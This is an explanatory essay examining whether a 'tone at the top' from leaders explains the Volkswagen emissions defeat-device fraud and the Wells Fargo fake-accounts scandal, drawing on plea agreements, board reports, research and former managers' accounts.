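# Tone at the top in the Volkswagen emissions and Wells Fargo fake-accounts scandals

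## The two scandals and the idea of tone at the top

The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the Wells Fargo fake-accounts scandal became widely known in 2015 and 2016. Engineers at Volkswagen, the German carmaker, installed software that kept diesel cars within pollution limits during official tests but let them exceed those limits on the road. Branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Each fraud went on for years and involved people at several levels, yet no court has found that a chief executive ordered it. A common explanation is that leaders caused the misconduct without asking for it, by setting hard targets, disliking bad news and accepting results without asking how staff had reached them. This is usually called a failure of "tone at the top". Companies that build artificial intelligence also work to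 ambitious targets and launch dates, so it matters whether the explanation is right.

### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing the EA 189, a family of diesel engines for passenger cars that it hoped to sell in the United States. American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that pollute city air and damage health, were about to become much stricter. In its January 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that managers in engine development had realised they could not meet the new limits and also attract enough buyers. They turned to software that recognised the official laboratory test, in which cars were run on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls properly during the test and cut them back at other times. This kind of feature is called a defeat device because it makes emissions controls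 work less well outside the official test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software, according to Scientific American's *What's Behind VW's Downfall and Secretive Emissions Deals*.

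Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to do well and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the permitted level of NOx. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen employees spent more than a year giving regulators false technical explanations. The affair became public in September 2015, when regulators announced a notice of violation in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

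Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, lost his job that month. Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026), and German authorities imposed further fines. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in 2025, subject to appeal, and the last planned criminal trials have hearing dates until the end of 2028.

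The software was useful to Volkswagen because controlling NOx makes a diesel car less convenient and more expensive to run. A diesel engine burns fuel in hot, highly compressed air, where nitrogen and oxygen combine to form NOx. The exhaust contains too much leftover oxygen for a petrol car's catalytic converter to remove the NOx. A NOx trap can store the gas but needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean itself. Another system sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, but it needs a tank and refills. The larger Audi models used AdBlue, and Volkswagen admitted that without the software, these cars would have had a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent services. The Systemic Justice Project's *Lie of Emission* explains that on the smaller engines, easing off the controls improved fuel economy and reduced wear on the soot filters. These benefits to drivers came with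 more NOx in the air that people breathed near roads.

### Wells Fargo

A retail bank makes money by charging more interest on loans than it pays on deposits, and from fees on cards and accounts. Selling existing customers more products, such as credit cards, is called cross-selling. It costs less than finding new customers, and customers with several products have more reason to stay. Wells Fargo described cross-selling as "the foundation of our business model" and promoted its cross-selling figures to investors.

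Selling customers more products pays only if they use them. An empty savings account earns the bank almost nothing, but it still counts as a sale. Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's retail division, understood this. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, she warned that a bank that rewarded its staff for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the result of an inquiry by the bank's independent directors, cites the email and remarks that Tolstedt did not follow her own advice.

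From 2002 to 2016, thousands of Wells Fargo employees met their sales goals partly by cheating, which the bank called "gaming". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, they forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards nobody had requested, and moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts to make the accounts look used. Some changed customers' contact details to keep the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them.

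The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practices in late 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. The case became a national scandal in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the city. The settlement concerned as many as 2.1 million accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. That is an upper estimate, because about 1.5 million were deposit accounts that analysts had flagged for suspicious movements of money without establishing that each was fake. By the time of the settlement, the bank had fired about 5,300 people over five years for sales-practice misconduct. Stumpf resigned in October 2016, the bank abolished product sales goals in its branches, and in 2020 it paid another $3 billion. The bank admitted to collecting millions of dollars in improper fees and interest, far less than it paid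 in penalties, and the false accounts mostly served to raise its sales figures.

### The explanation as a chain of claims

Tone at the top, a phrase with a long history in auditing, is what staff infer from leaders' words, targets, rewards and reactions about which conduct is really wanted. Official statements are only one part of it. Wells Fargo's published values in 2012 promised to start from what the customer needed, while its branches worked to sales goals, and an employee could see which of the two decided promotions. The mechanism is implicit pressure: pressure to break rules that comes from targets, threats and rewards, with no order to break them. Put this way, the explanation contains five claims:

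1. Leaders set a target and make clear that it matters greatly.
2. Staff cannot reach it honestly.
3. Leaders punish or ignore those who bring this news.
4. Staff conclude that results matter more than rules.
5. Misconduct spreads and persists, because those who cheat appear to succeed.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. Company plans and emails can establish what leaders asked for. It is harder to establish whether staff could have delivered it honestly, since few targets are impossible on their own. Volkswagen admitted only that its engineers could not build a clean diesel that would also sell well enough in America. The demands were impossible to meet together, and somebody senior could have relaxed one of them by accepting a more expensive car, a smaller boot or a later launch.

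Whether tone at the top explains the misconduct therefore depends largely on what happened to bad news. If subordinates explained the conflict to a leader who told them to carry on, the leader made a decision, and talk of tone understates the leader's responsibility. If they kept quiet because people who reported problems earlier had suffered for it, tone is a fitting explanation. The leader then also gains plausible deniability, meaning they can credibly deny knowledge because nobody told them or they did not ask. The answer can differ between levels of management. Volkswagen admitted that senior engineering managers approved the software over subordinates' objections, so the pressure on the engineers below them was hardly implicit. Tone might still explain why those managers approved it.

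The hardest claim to check is what staff concluded about results and rules, because researchers can't observe beliefs directly. They must rely on what people wrote at the time, what people later said under questioning, or experiments that change a target and record how people behave. The spread of misconduct is easier to track, using counts of cases by year and region.

Some scholars see the target itself as the main cause. *Managing Impressions Rather Than Emissions* (2021), an article in *Organization Studies*, treats Volkswagen as a case of stretch goals, meaning goals set beyond what existing methods can deliver. It argues that the company embraced contradictory promises in words and "achieved" them by managing appearances. A courteous leader who welcomed criticism could also set such a goal, and that case would be a good test of how much the rest of the chain adds.

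### Rival explanations

Stumpf attributed the trouble to a few bad employees. If he was right, cases should have been rare and scattered, and dismissals should have ended them. But the misconduct continued even though the bank dismissed about 1% of the division's workforce each year. His explanation is still partly plausible, because many people worked under the same goals and there is no evidence that all of them cheated. Individual character or local managers must account for part of why some employees cheated and others did not.

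Badly designed incentives are an alternative explanation to tone at the top. A bonus that counts accounts opened, whether or not anyone uses them, encourages gaming under any leader, and the remedy would be a better formula. The two explanations overlap because staff judge the tone partly by what leaders reward. But a bonus formula doesn't explain cheating done mainly to avoid humiliation or dismissal. Wells Fargo's directors found that employees who had broken the rules cited sales pressure more often than bonuses, which favours tone, or at least fear, over the pay formula as an explanation.

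Weak controls are another possible explanation. Wells Fargo let each division run its own risk and personnel departments under the motto "run it like you own it", so the people who should have caught the fraud answered to the managers they needed to challenge. Good controls might have stopped the cheating early, even in a harsh sales culture. In a background paper for a legislative hearing, the California State Assembly Banking and Finance Committee (2017) identified four root causes in the findings of the bank's own directors: aggressive selling, decentralised controls, reluctance to see the problem as systemic, and the conduct of a few senior people.

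Regulators bear some of the blame for the Volkswagen scandal. In *How They Did It*, an analysis of the defeat-device code, Contag, Li and colleagues point out that regulators used standardised tests and measured tailpipe emissions without examining the car's software. A carmaker that knew the test in advance could therefore program its cars to pass. This explains how the fraud could work and why it lasted, but it does not by itself explain why Volkswagen cheated in the way it did, because other carmakers faced the same test.

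The most serious challenge to the tone-at-the-top explanation is that other carmakers' diesels also exceeded emissions limits on the road. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory. The average was more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. If nearly every carmaker did much the same, the personality of one company's leaders explains little. The Conversation's *The Volkswagen scandal* suggests that pollution-control specialists had come to treat breaking the rules as normal, a process known as the normalisation of deviance. But other makers openly claimed legal exemptions, such as the one that lets a car reduce its controls to protect the engine, whereas Volkswagen hid software designed to recognise the test. An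 industry habit may therefore explain high diesel emissions in general without explaining Volkswagen's concealment. For Wells Fargo, the equivalent question is whether other banks with sales goals produced fake accounts at a similar rate.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Corporate admissions are strong evidence of what happened, because a company rarely confesses to crimes it did not commit, but their wording is negotiated. Volkswagen agreed never to contradict its statement of facts in public, though the statement openly omits some of what the company and prosecutors knew. It also uses "supervisors" to mean people below the Management Board, the body that runs a German company, so its list of those who approved the software includes no one on that board. Former managers can testify about how leaders reacted to bad news, which admissions do not describe well, but subordinates and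 chief executives have every reason to blame each other. Company data can show misconduct rising and falling with the targets, but dismissal figures include only people the company caught. Trials test evidence under cross-examination, but they decide only whether one person committed one offence, so an acquittal does not prove that the culture was healthy. Comparison with other firms can rule out some explanations, though firms differ in many ways at once. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually with small stakes and among strangers. Field studies observe real workplaces but often cannot show whether bad leadership caused the misconduct or merely accompanied it.

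The Wells Fargo report calls for particular care because the directors behind it had a stake in its findings. Four directors oversaw an investigation that covered their own board, and they published the report about two weeks before shareholders voted on their seats. A critic noted in *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had recommended votes against all four. Tolstedt, who received most of the blame, declined on her lawyers' advice to be interviewed. The investigators also did not question Richard Kovacevich, the chief executive before Stumpf, although some observers trace the sales culture to his time. Findings that embarrass the directors or rest on the bank's own records deserve more trust than the directors' judgments about colleagues who had already left.

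Hindsight affects all of this evidence except the experiments and some of the field studies. Investigators worked backwards from a known fraud, and a demanding executive looks more sinister once the fraud is public. Similar executives run companies without such frauds, but nobody investigates them as thoroughly. Two companies selected because they failed can illustrate how pressure may lead to fraud, but not how often it does.

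## What Volkswagen's guilty plea shows about how the defeat device was built

The fullest official account of who decided what at Volkswagen is a 30-page Statement of Facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen and the department negotiated its wording, which identifies six managers, all below the Management Board, only as Supervisors A to F. None of the six was a party to the statement, and prosecutors were still investigating individuals at the time. Volkswagen limited its admissions to American law, which left its position in European courts open.

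In October 2015 Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American subsidiary, suggested to a congressional subcommittee that a couple of software engineers were to blame. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* says that dozens of employees, executives and officers took part. The plea is much closer to Maryland's version. Four of the six supervisors ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand at different times. Supervisor B held the job from May 2005 to April 2007, C until March 2011, A from October 2011 to July 2013, and D from October 2013. Volkswagen admitted that each of them knew the cars failed American limits and that software hid the failure. The fraud continued through three changes of department head, so one dishonest manager can't explain it.

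### The approvals of 2006 and 2007

US'07 was Volkswagen's project to sell diesel passenger cars in the United States. The company had committed to diesel in 2005, while Toyota and General Motors were investing in hybrids, according to the *Complaint* (2019) in a civil suit by the SEC, the American securities regulator. By 2006, a team under Supervisors B, C and F was designing the EA 189 engine for the project.

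In his own guilty plea, James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, gave an account of the choice that followed. The plea, which appears in Equipo Nizkor's *Text of the plea agreement entered into by Volkswagen engineer* (2016), describes a conflict between customers' expectations and the new limits, which Volkswagen later admitted too. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*, leaves out the customers and reports only that the engineers could not design an engine that met the limits, which makes the problem sound technically impossible to solve.

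Part of the conflict was that feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which loads the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite New York State's allegation that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when Volkswagen had to meet a 120,000-mile standard.

The idea for the software came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, according to New York's lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2016). In 1999, Audi engineers working on a large diesel for Europe found a way to remove the engine's clatter at start-up, but it pushed emissions above European limits. According to the lawsuit, Audi got around the limits with defeat device software, which it called the "Acoustic Function" and used in European diesels from 2004 to 2008.

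On 17 May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer emailed colleagues in engine development about this function. The engineer called it "pure" cycle-beating, meaning software that exists to cheat a test cycle, and warned that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" for US'07. The engineer may have objected to cheating itself, or only to cheating so crudely that regulators would notice.

Later objections were clearly about whether the software was proper. Throughout 2006, Supervisor F authorised engineers to use it although some employees had raised concerns. That autumn, lower-level engineers raised the matter with Supervisor B, with the support of their own supervisors. At a meeting in about November, they explained what the software was for and how it worked. Supervisor B decided to continue and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. That instruction shows that Supervisor B had understood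 the briefing and could no longer plausibly deny knowing what the software was for.

By March 2007 the team was deceiving regulators in person. Liang admitted attending meetings with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board where his colleagues described the emissions technology in detail but left out the software.

Technical problems and disagreements over the project's direction led to a contentious meeting on 5 October 2007. Volkswagen's account doesn't make clear how far the dispute was about ethics. Supervisor C, who chaired the meeting, let Supervisor F's team proceed, knowing that the cars could pass the American tests only with the software. Six weeks later C emailed F and others photographs of himself with the governor of California at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

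The SEC alleges that people higher in the company knew about the defeat device. According to its complaint, engineers told Winterkorn and other executives about it at a meeting in November 2007, where at least one person warned of damage to Volkswagen's reputation. The plea agreement does not mention this meeting, and it would be unwise to treat the allegation as established.

### How the software recognised a test

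Contag and colleagues worked out how the defeat device operated by analyzing its software. Bosch, a German supplier, made the engine-control computer and wrote its code. Carmakers then adjusted the code by filling in numbers for each model. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. But the numbers for the defeat device included the time and distance profiles of official emissions tests, which nobody could enter by accident or mistake for noise control.

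The function kept its old name and appeared in Bosch's documents as the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer was the carmaker. It came on when the engine started, as long as temperatures and air pressure were within limits that almost any journey would meet, so the car began the trip in its clean mode. The car switched to road mode only when its movements no longer matched any test stored in its memory.

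To decide whether the car was being tested, the software measured the time since the car first passed a set speed and the distance it had covered. For each stored test, two curves gave the shortest and longest distances a car on that test could have covered by that time. If the car's distance fell outside that range, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the journey. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to road mode.

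As a simplified example, suppose the software stores two tests, each at a steady speed. The first has the length and average speed of the main American city test, which covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, or about 21 miles per hour. The second is an invented fast-road test at 48 miles per hour. The software allows an error of half a mile either way.

| Time | City test allows | Fast test allows | Car in the laboratory | Commuter's car |
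|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 to 0.9 miles | 0.3 to 1.3 miles | 0.4 miles: fits both | 0.6 miles: fits both |
| 5 minutes | 1.3 to 2.3 miles | 3.5 to 4.5 miles | 1.8 miles: fits city test | 3.8 miles: fits fast test |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 to 4.0 miles | 7.5 to 8.5 miles | 3.5 miles: fits city test | 6.5 miles: fits neither |

The laboratory car stays within the limits for the city test and remains clean throughout. The commuter drives too fast for the city test, then meets traffic and falls behind the pace of the fast test. By the tenth minute the software has ruled out both tests, and the car begins to pollute. The real software stored up to seven profiles, with curves that followed each test's pattern of speeds. It could also leave clean mode when a timer or a count of engine revolutions passed a set value.

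In road mode the computer used different engine settings, including the amounts of fuel injected and exhaust gas recirculated. The acoustic condition, which began as a function related to engine noise, affected two engine subsystems in a Bosch document from June 2005 and ten in one from March 2009. By then it affected most of the systems that determined exhaust emissions.

These documents' dates also bear on the engineer's email. Versions from November and December 2006 contain no comparison with test profiles, while versions from May 2007 compare the car's progress with five. So in the year after the engineer called the function too blatant to use, it became better at telling a test from a real journey. The dates can't prove that the email or the November meeting led to the change, but they fit Supervisor B's instruction not to get caught better than they fit an effort to make the software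 legal.

Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device of this type in 406. They got some of their material from car enthusiasts who modify engines, and could not be certain all of it was authentic. But they checked that the central features of the documents matched the code, and many of the software files came from Volkswagen's site for repair shops.

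The software in Audi's 3.0-litre engine injected less AdBlue on the road than during a test, so the AdBlue tank could be kept small. Volkswagen and Porsche also sold cars with this engine. The plea has much less detail on this device. It gives the commercial reason but describes no objection, meeting or approval at Audi, so it doesn't show whether managers there overruled their engineers as Volkswagen's did.

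### The hardware failures of 2012

A weakness in the design eventually forced Volkswagen's managers to reconsider it. Cars started in clean mode and stayed there until the software had ruled out every test, so some stayed in it too long on ordinary roads. Volkswagen had not designed the 2.0-litre cars to run that way for long periods. In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected extra stress on the exhaust system.

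In July 2012 engineers explained this at separate meetings to Supervisor A and to Supervisor E, a manager in quality and product safety. They brought a document showing how the software worked, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. Supervisor A had joined Volkswagen only in October 2011, when the fraud was already about five years old, and had a chance to end it. In Supervisor E, the engineers were telling a quality and safety manager about a defect in cars on the road, which they could not explain without describing the crime.

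The engineers' remedy was to have cars start in road mode instead of clean mode, then switch to clean mode when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on laboratory rollers. Some employees again expressed concern and asked Supervisor A for a decision. He authorised the steering-wheel function in about April 2013.

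Volkswagen installed the new software in new cars and later added it to existing ones during maintenance. Employees told customers and regulators that the 2014 update would improve the cars. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four software versions for the Passat, apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating. Software for that month's models also matched more test cycles than almost any other they examined. As the software stored more tests, more ordinary journeys would have resembled one of them, which made a second clue such as the steering check more useful.

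By 2013, employees had questioned the propriety of the software in at least two periods, several years apart and under different department heads. Each time, a senior manager heard what the software did and approved it. Engineers in the engine department were therefore acting with their managers' explicit approval, not just under implicit pressure.

It is harder to know why the engineers asked. An engineer who thought results mattered more than rules would have had little reason to raise the question, except to get a manager's approval on record in case the fraud came out. Whatever their reason, the engineers continued the work once they had their answer. The Statement of Facts does not describe anyone punishing or threatening an objector, but prosecutors wrote it to establish crimes, so the omission is weak evidence that such threats did not occur. The record supports the part of the tone-at-the-top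 explanation in which leaders ignore bad news, but leaves open whether they also punished the people who reported it.

Pressure from above might still explain why Supervisors B, C and A said yes. Volkswagen admitted that selling diesels in America was an important strategic goal, but its account contains no conversation in which a board member set any of the supervisors a target or reacted to a problem. The closest evidence of involvement higher up is in the calculation of the company's fine, which includes an increase because "high-level personnel" in a unit of at least 5,000 employees took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. Volkswagen neither contested nor adopted the calculation. Supervisor A led about 10,000 people for a time, so the increase need not refer to anyone on the Management Board.

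### The road tests and the false explanations

A small research project began to expose the deception. West Virginia University's engineers received about $69,000 for it, roughly a third of what they had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five California routes that included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

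The American NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile. One car exceeded it by 15 to 35 times on the five routes and another by 5 to 20 times. When California's regulators ran the same two cars through the official test on rollers, the first emitted about half the permitted amount and the second just over a third. The researchers had found no fault codes, and they had measured the cars on the road with warm engines, so the extra pollution that follows a cold start could not explain the difference.

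The third car, from another maker, stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road. It used urea and averaged 27 miles per gallon on the motorway, against about 45 for the two dirtier cars. Its results show that a diesel could run fairly cleanly in much real driving, but not that Volkswagen could have achieved this while keeping its fuel economy, the two goals Liang described as conflicting.

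Thompson and colleagues named no makes, accused nobody of cheating and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The university named Volkswagen in WVU Today (2015), after the scandal broke. According to the SEC, though, Volkswagen employees in the audience recognised the company's cars at once when the researchers presented their results in San Diego in March 2014.

Engineers at Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg formed a task force to prepare answers for regulators. Supervisors A, D and E, among others, decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April 2014 task force members showed Supervisor E the road-test results and the substantial fines the company could face. When an employee emailed Supervisor D in May about the risks, D asked him to "please treat" the issue "confidentially". In October Volkswagen staff told the California regulators that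 driving patterns and technical factors explained the difference. Early in 2015 the company recalled cars for what it presented as a repair. Liang admitted that the new software lowered emissions in some of the cars but left the defeat device in place.

Audi did the same for its larger engine. In January 2015 California refused to approve the next year's 3.0-litre models until Audi confirmed they did not share the problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and California approved cars for sale the next day.

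In a 2016 shareholder case, Volkswagen's lawyers argued that American fines for defeat devices had been low. The largest, against Hyundai and Kia in 2014, came to about $91 a car, according to the filing quoted by the Maryland Department of the Environment. This suggests an alternative to the tone explanation, that managers simply judged cheating to be cheap. But the lawyers were defending the company's failure to warn investors, so their argument is poor evidence of what anyone thought in 2006. It is also hard to reconcile with the April 2014 presentation and with an internal estimate, alleged by the SEC, that the fraud could cost Volkswagen more than $20 billion.

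The concealment ended after regulators threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's 2016 models. On about 18 August 2015, Supervisors A and D, with others, approved a script for the next day's meeting with regulators in California that kept the software secret. At the meeting, one employee disregarded the instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. This was the first time anyone at Volkswagen had told a regulator the truth, almost nine years after Supervisor B's meeting. On 3 September, Supervisor D formally admitted the defeat device to regulators but gave the false impression that he had only just learned of it.

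Even then, the company admitted to using a defeat device only in its 2.0-litre cars. On 2 November, after the EPA accused it of using one in the 3.0-litre engine too, Volkswagen publicly denied the accusation. Under questioning on 19 November, Audi representatives admitted to the EPA that it was true.

Between the employee's disclosure and the formal admission, staff began destroying evidence. An in-house lawyer, whom the plea calls Attorney A, met engineers on about 27 and 31 August. The lawyer told them that a formal order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files before the order arrived. At least two employees also asked a Berlin engineering firm, half owned by Volkswagen, to delete its copies. Supervisor A obtained a hard drive of managers' emails from Supervisor D's office and later asked an assistant to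 throw it away.

About 40 people at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. This episode fits the idea of implicit direction better than the decisions about the engine do. In Volkswagen's account of the August meetings, nobody ordered the deletions. Listeners worked out what a senior colleague seemed to want, and word of the lawyer's advice spread to people who had not been there. But Volkswagen admitted that the employees who deleted files were protecting themselves as well as the company, and some might have done so without any hint from a lawyer.

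## What former managers say about leadership under Piëch and Winterkorn

Accounts of pressure from Volkswagen's Management Board come from former executives, rivals and journalists, not from the company's guilty plea. Most of them concern Ferdinand Piëch, who dominated the company for more than two decades, and his protégé Martin Winterkorn, who became chief executive in 2007.

### Two engineers in charge

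Piëch was chief executive from 1993 to 2002 and then chaired the Supervisory Board until April 2015. The chairman of a German supervisory board is meant to oversee the executives without running the company. At most German companies, he settles sensitive questions with the shareholders' representatives before the full board meets. A former director quoted in Gulf News' *A scandal rooted in a moribund corporate culture*, a reprinted Financial Times article, said Piëch went first to the works council, which represents employees, and then presented the shareholders' side with an agreed position. A former senior executive said the board was "really just for show". In 2005 Piëch backed the works council in making a trade unionist head of personnel, against the wishes of the chief executive, Bernd Pischetsrieder, whom he later ousted.

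The best-known story about Piëch's manner comes from Bob Lutz, a former executive at Chrysler and General Motors. In *One Man Established the Culture That Led to VW's Emissions Scandal*, Lutz (2015) recalled complimenting Piëch at an industry dinner in the 1990s on how closely the new Golf's body panels fitted together. Piëch explained that he had called in all his body engineers and manufacturing people and threatened to replace them if the fits did not improve. Lutz called this style a "reign of terror" and Piëch "more than likely the root cause" of the diesel scandal. He added that whether Piëch had known about the software was "immaterial".

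Lutz was a competitor, as Automotive News Europe's *Lutz places blame for VW scandal on Piech* (2015) points out, and he was recalling a conversation about twenty years old. Even if he remembered it perfectly, the story fits his conclusion poorly, because the threat produced excellent body panels. The engineers could do what Piëch demanded, and anyone could check the gaps with a gauge. A threat is more likely to produce fraud when staff can't meet the demand honestly and the boss can't easily see how they met it, as was the case with NOx emissions on American roads.

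Winterkorn was a metallurgist who had worked at Bosch and Audi. According to ProPublica, he carried a micrometer to measure parts himself. In 2014 he was Germany's highest-paid chief executive. In a video shot at the 2011 Frankfurt motor show, he adjusts the steering wheel in a rival's car and finds that it moves silently, unlike Volkswagen's. He barks the surname of his design chief, Klaus Bischoff, and complains that nothing clonks. The video was public four years before the scandal, so hindsight can't have influenced it. According to an unnamed Volkswagen source, he lectured engineers about waste on a test drive in America in July 2013 because the paint on a Beetle was less than a millimetre too thick.

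### Strategy 2018 and the American diesel

Soon after taking over, Winterkorn decided to make Volkswagen the world's biggest carmaker under a plan called Strategy 2018. In its annual report for 2012, Volkswagen listed four goals: sales of more than 10 million vehicles a year, a long-term pre-tax return on sales of at least 8%, world leadership in customer satisfaction and quality, and becoming the industry's top employer. The company had sold a record 6.2 million vehicles in 2008, according to WardsAuto, so the sales goal meant growing by more than 60% in a decade while also earning a good margin.

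The American sales target was steeper. Volkswagen wanted to sell a million cars a year in the United States by 2018, 800,000 under its own name and 200,000 Audis. CBS News noted that this was far more than the company had ever sold there, even at the height of the Beetle's popularity. Companies often keep such targets private in case they miss them, but Jonathan Browning, who ran the American business, told the Associated Press in early 2013 that Volkswagen had published its growth plan in 2007 so that employees would feel accountable. He called it a clear signal inside the company that "business as usual won't deliver that sort of sales".

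Browning's remark is among the best evidence that leaders set a target and made clear it mattered greatly. He was defending the policy before there was a scandal to explain, and he described the pressure as deliberate. He left the company later that year. Volkswagen sources told Reuters at the time that he had been fired for missing aggressive sales targets.

Volkswagen hoped diesel would set it apart from Toyota's hybrids in America. Diesels used little fuel without being less powerful, and they were only about 5% of the American car market in 2007, so they seemed to have plenty of room to grow. By early 2013 they made up roughly a fifth of Volkswagen's American sales, and Browning said customers had taken to "clean diesel" faster than the company expected.

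Volkswagen could have bought a legal way to control NOx. In 2005, Wolfgang Bernhard, then head of the Volkswagen brand, decided to use BlueTec, Daimler's urea system. Regele (2019), in *Put it in your pipe and smoke it*, a master's thesis that draws on the journalist Jack Ewing's book about the scandal, explains why the plan failed. BlueTec added about $350 to the cost of a car, and Volkswagen's engineers disliked adopting a competitor's technology. Piëch also feared that Daimler might try to take over Volkswagen. The alternative, a NOx trap, was cheaper, but with it the soot filters wore out quickly.

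Winterkorn's targets and temper as chief executive can't explain why the fraud began, because Supervisor B approved the software in about November 2006, before Winterkorn took that job and before Volkswagen announced Strategy 2018. Pischetsrieder was still in charge and, according to Regele, had tried to loosen Piëch's top-down style. The timing conflicts with a case study by Luann Lynch, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, which attributes the decision to Winterkorn. As Board Agenda summarises it, he rejected Daimler's technology and gave his own engineers a tight deadline, which led directly to the software. His targets and temper may help to explain why later managers continued the fraud, including in 2012, when failing parts gave them a reason to stop. Piëch chaired the Supervisory Board throughout, so the dates don't rule out his influence.

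Volkswagen's plan for the American market was failing even with illegal diesels on sale. The Volkswagen brand sold 349,440 cars in the United States in 2015, less than half its goal for 2018, although Audi had already passed its own target, according to WardsAuto's *Volume No Longer VW's Prime Target*. The scandal affected only the last months of 2015.

### Fear, ambition and silence

In *Fear and respect*, which Reuters published three weeks after Volkswagen admitted cheating, five former executives described a climate of fear under Winterkorn (Cremer and Bergin, 2015). One said his pulse went up whenever he had to see the chief executive, and that bringing bad news could become "quite unpleasant and loud and quite demeaning", but he gave no specific examples. A former sales executive said that pressure soared under the sales target, and that people who disliked it left or were "performance-managed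 out of the business". Several former managers said few executives dared to approach Winterkorn.

These accounts are useful evidence of how senior people experienced their boss, but the witnesses were anonymous former employees. Some may have left unhappily, and all spoke when nearly everyone was looking for someone to blame. None of the quoted remarks concerns the diesel engine. Executives who met Winterkorn in person were several levels above the engineers who first objected to the software, and may have passed the pressure down or absorbed some of it.

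Other colleagues defended Winterkorn under their own names. Bischoff, the man he had shouted for in the video, agreed that Winterkorn "went through the roof" when things went wrong. But he said it was wrong to portray Winterkorn as ruthless, and described him as extremely human, with a soft spot for people's personal troubles. Bischoff still worked for Volkswagen, so he had reason to be tactful. His account is compatible with the critics', because a boss can be kind in private and still frighten people who bring him problems. Marc Trahan, a retired executive at the American subsidiary, said Winterkorn would never have let the cheating continue had he known it broke American law.

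Winterkorn thought his staff should have spoken up more. In 2014 he complained to *Der Spiegel* that American managers had failed to press him to update the Passat, saying they "should have jumped on my desk". He was talking about an ageing model, not emissions, but the remark suggests he sincerely believed that staff could bring him problems. But Browning had already left by then, after a period in which Winterkorn had blamed the American managers for a series of problems. Staff deciding whether to speak up could learn more from what had happened to Browning than from what Winterkorn said afterwards.

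Bernd Osterloh, head of the works council and a member of the Supervisory Board, wrote to staff within a week of the scandal breaking that Volkswagen needed a climate in which "problems aren't hidden but can be openly communicated to superiors". His statement carries more weight than the anonymous interviews because he was an insider speaking under his own name. But it also suited him to blame management's conduct, since he sat on the board that oversaw management.

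Jack Ewing, who covered the scandal for *The New York Times*, gave a fuller version of the fear explanation in his book *Faster, Higher, Farther*. According to the description by its publisher, W. W. Norton, the culture fostered by Piëch and Winterkorn drove employees to use illegal methods in pursuit of impossible sales targets. Ewing told Knowledge at Wharton that, as far as he knew, nobody had received a bonus or become rich from the fraud, and that employees were trying to keep their jobs. He also pointed to Volkswagen's earlier scandals, over industrial espionage in the 1990s and the bribery of labour representatives in 2005. Neither led to real reform, and he thought employees could conclude that misconduct was acceptable if nobody caught them. That lesson would have reached even staff who never met Piëch.

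Uwe Jean Heuser, economics editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, doubted that fear was the main motive. In MPR News' *How VW's drive to be No. 1 may have put it in reverse*, he described engineers who had risen with Piëch and Winterkorn, shared their wish to be first and wanted their applause. A promise to protect employees who report problems can reassure those who are afraid, but it does little to sway an engineer who wants to be the one who solved the problem. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either motive, and the same people may have had both.

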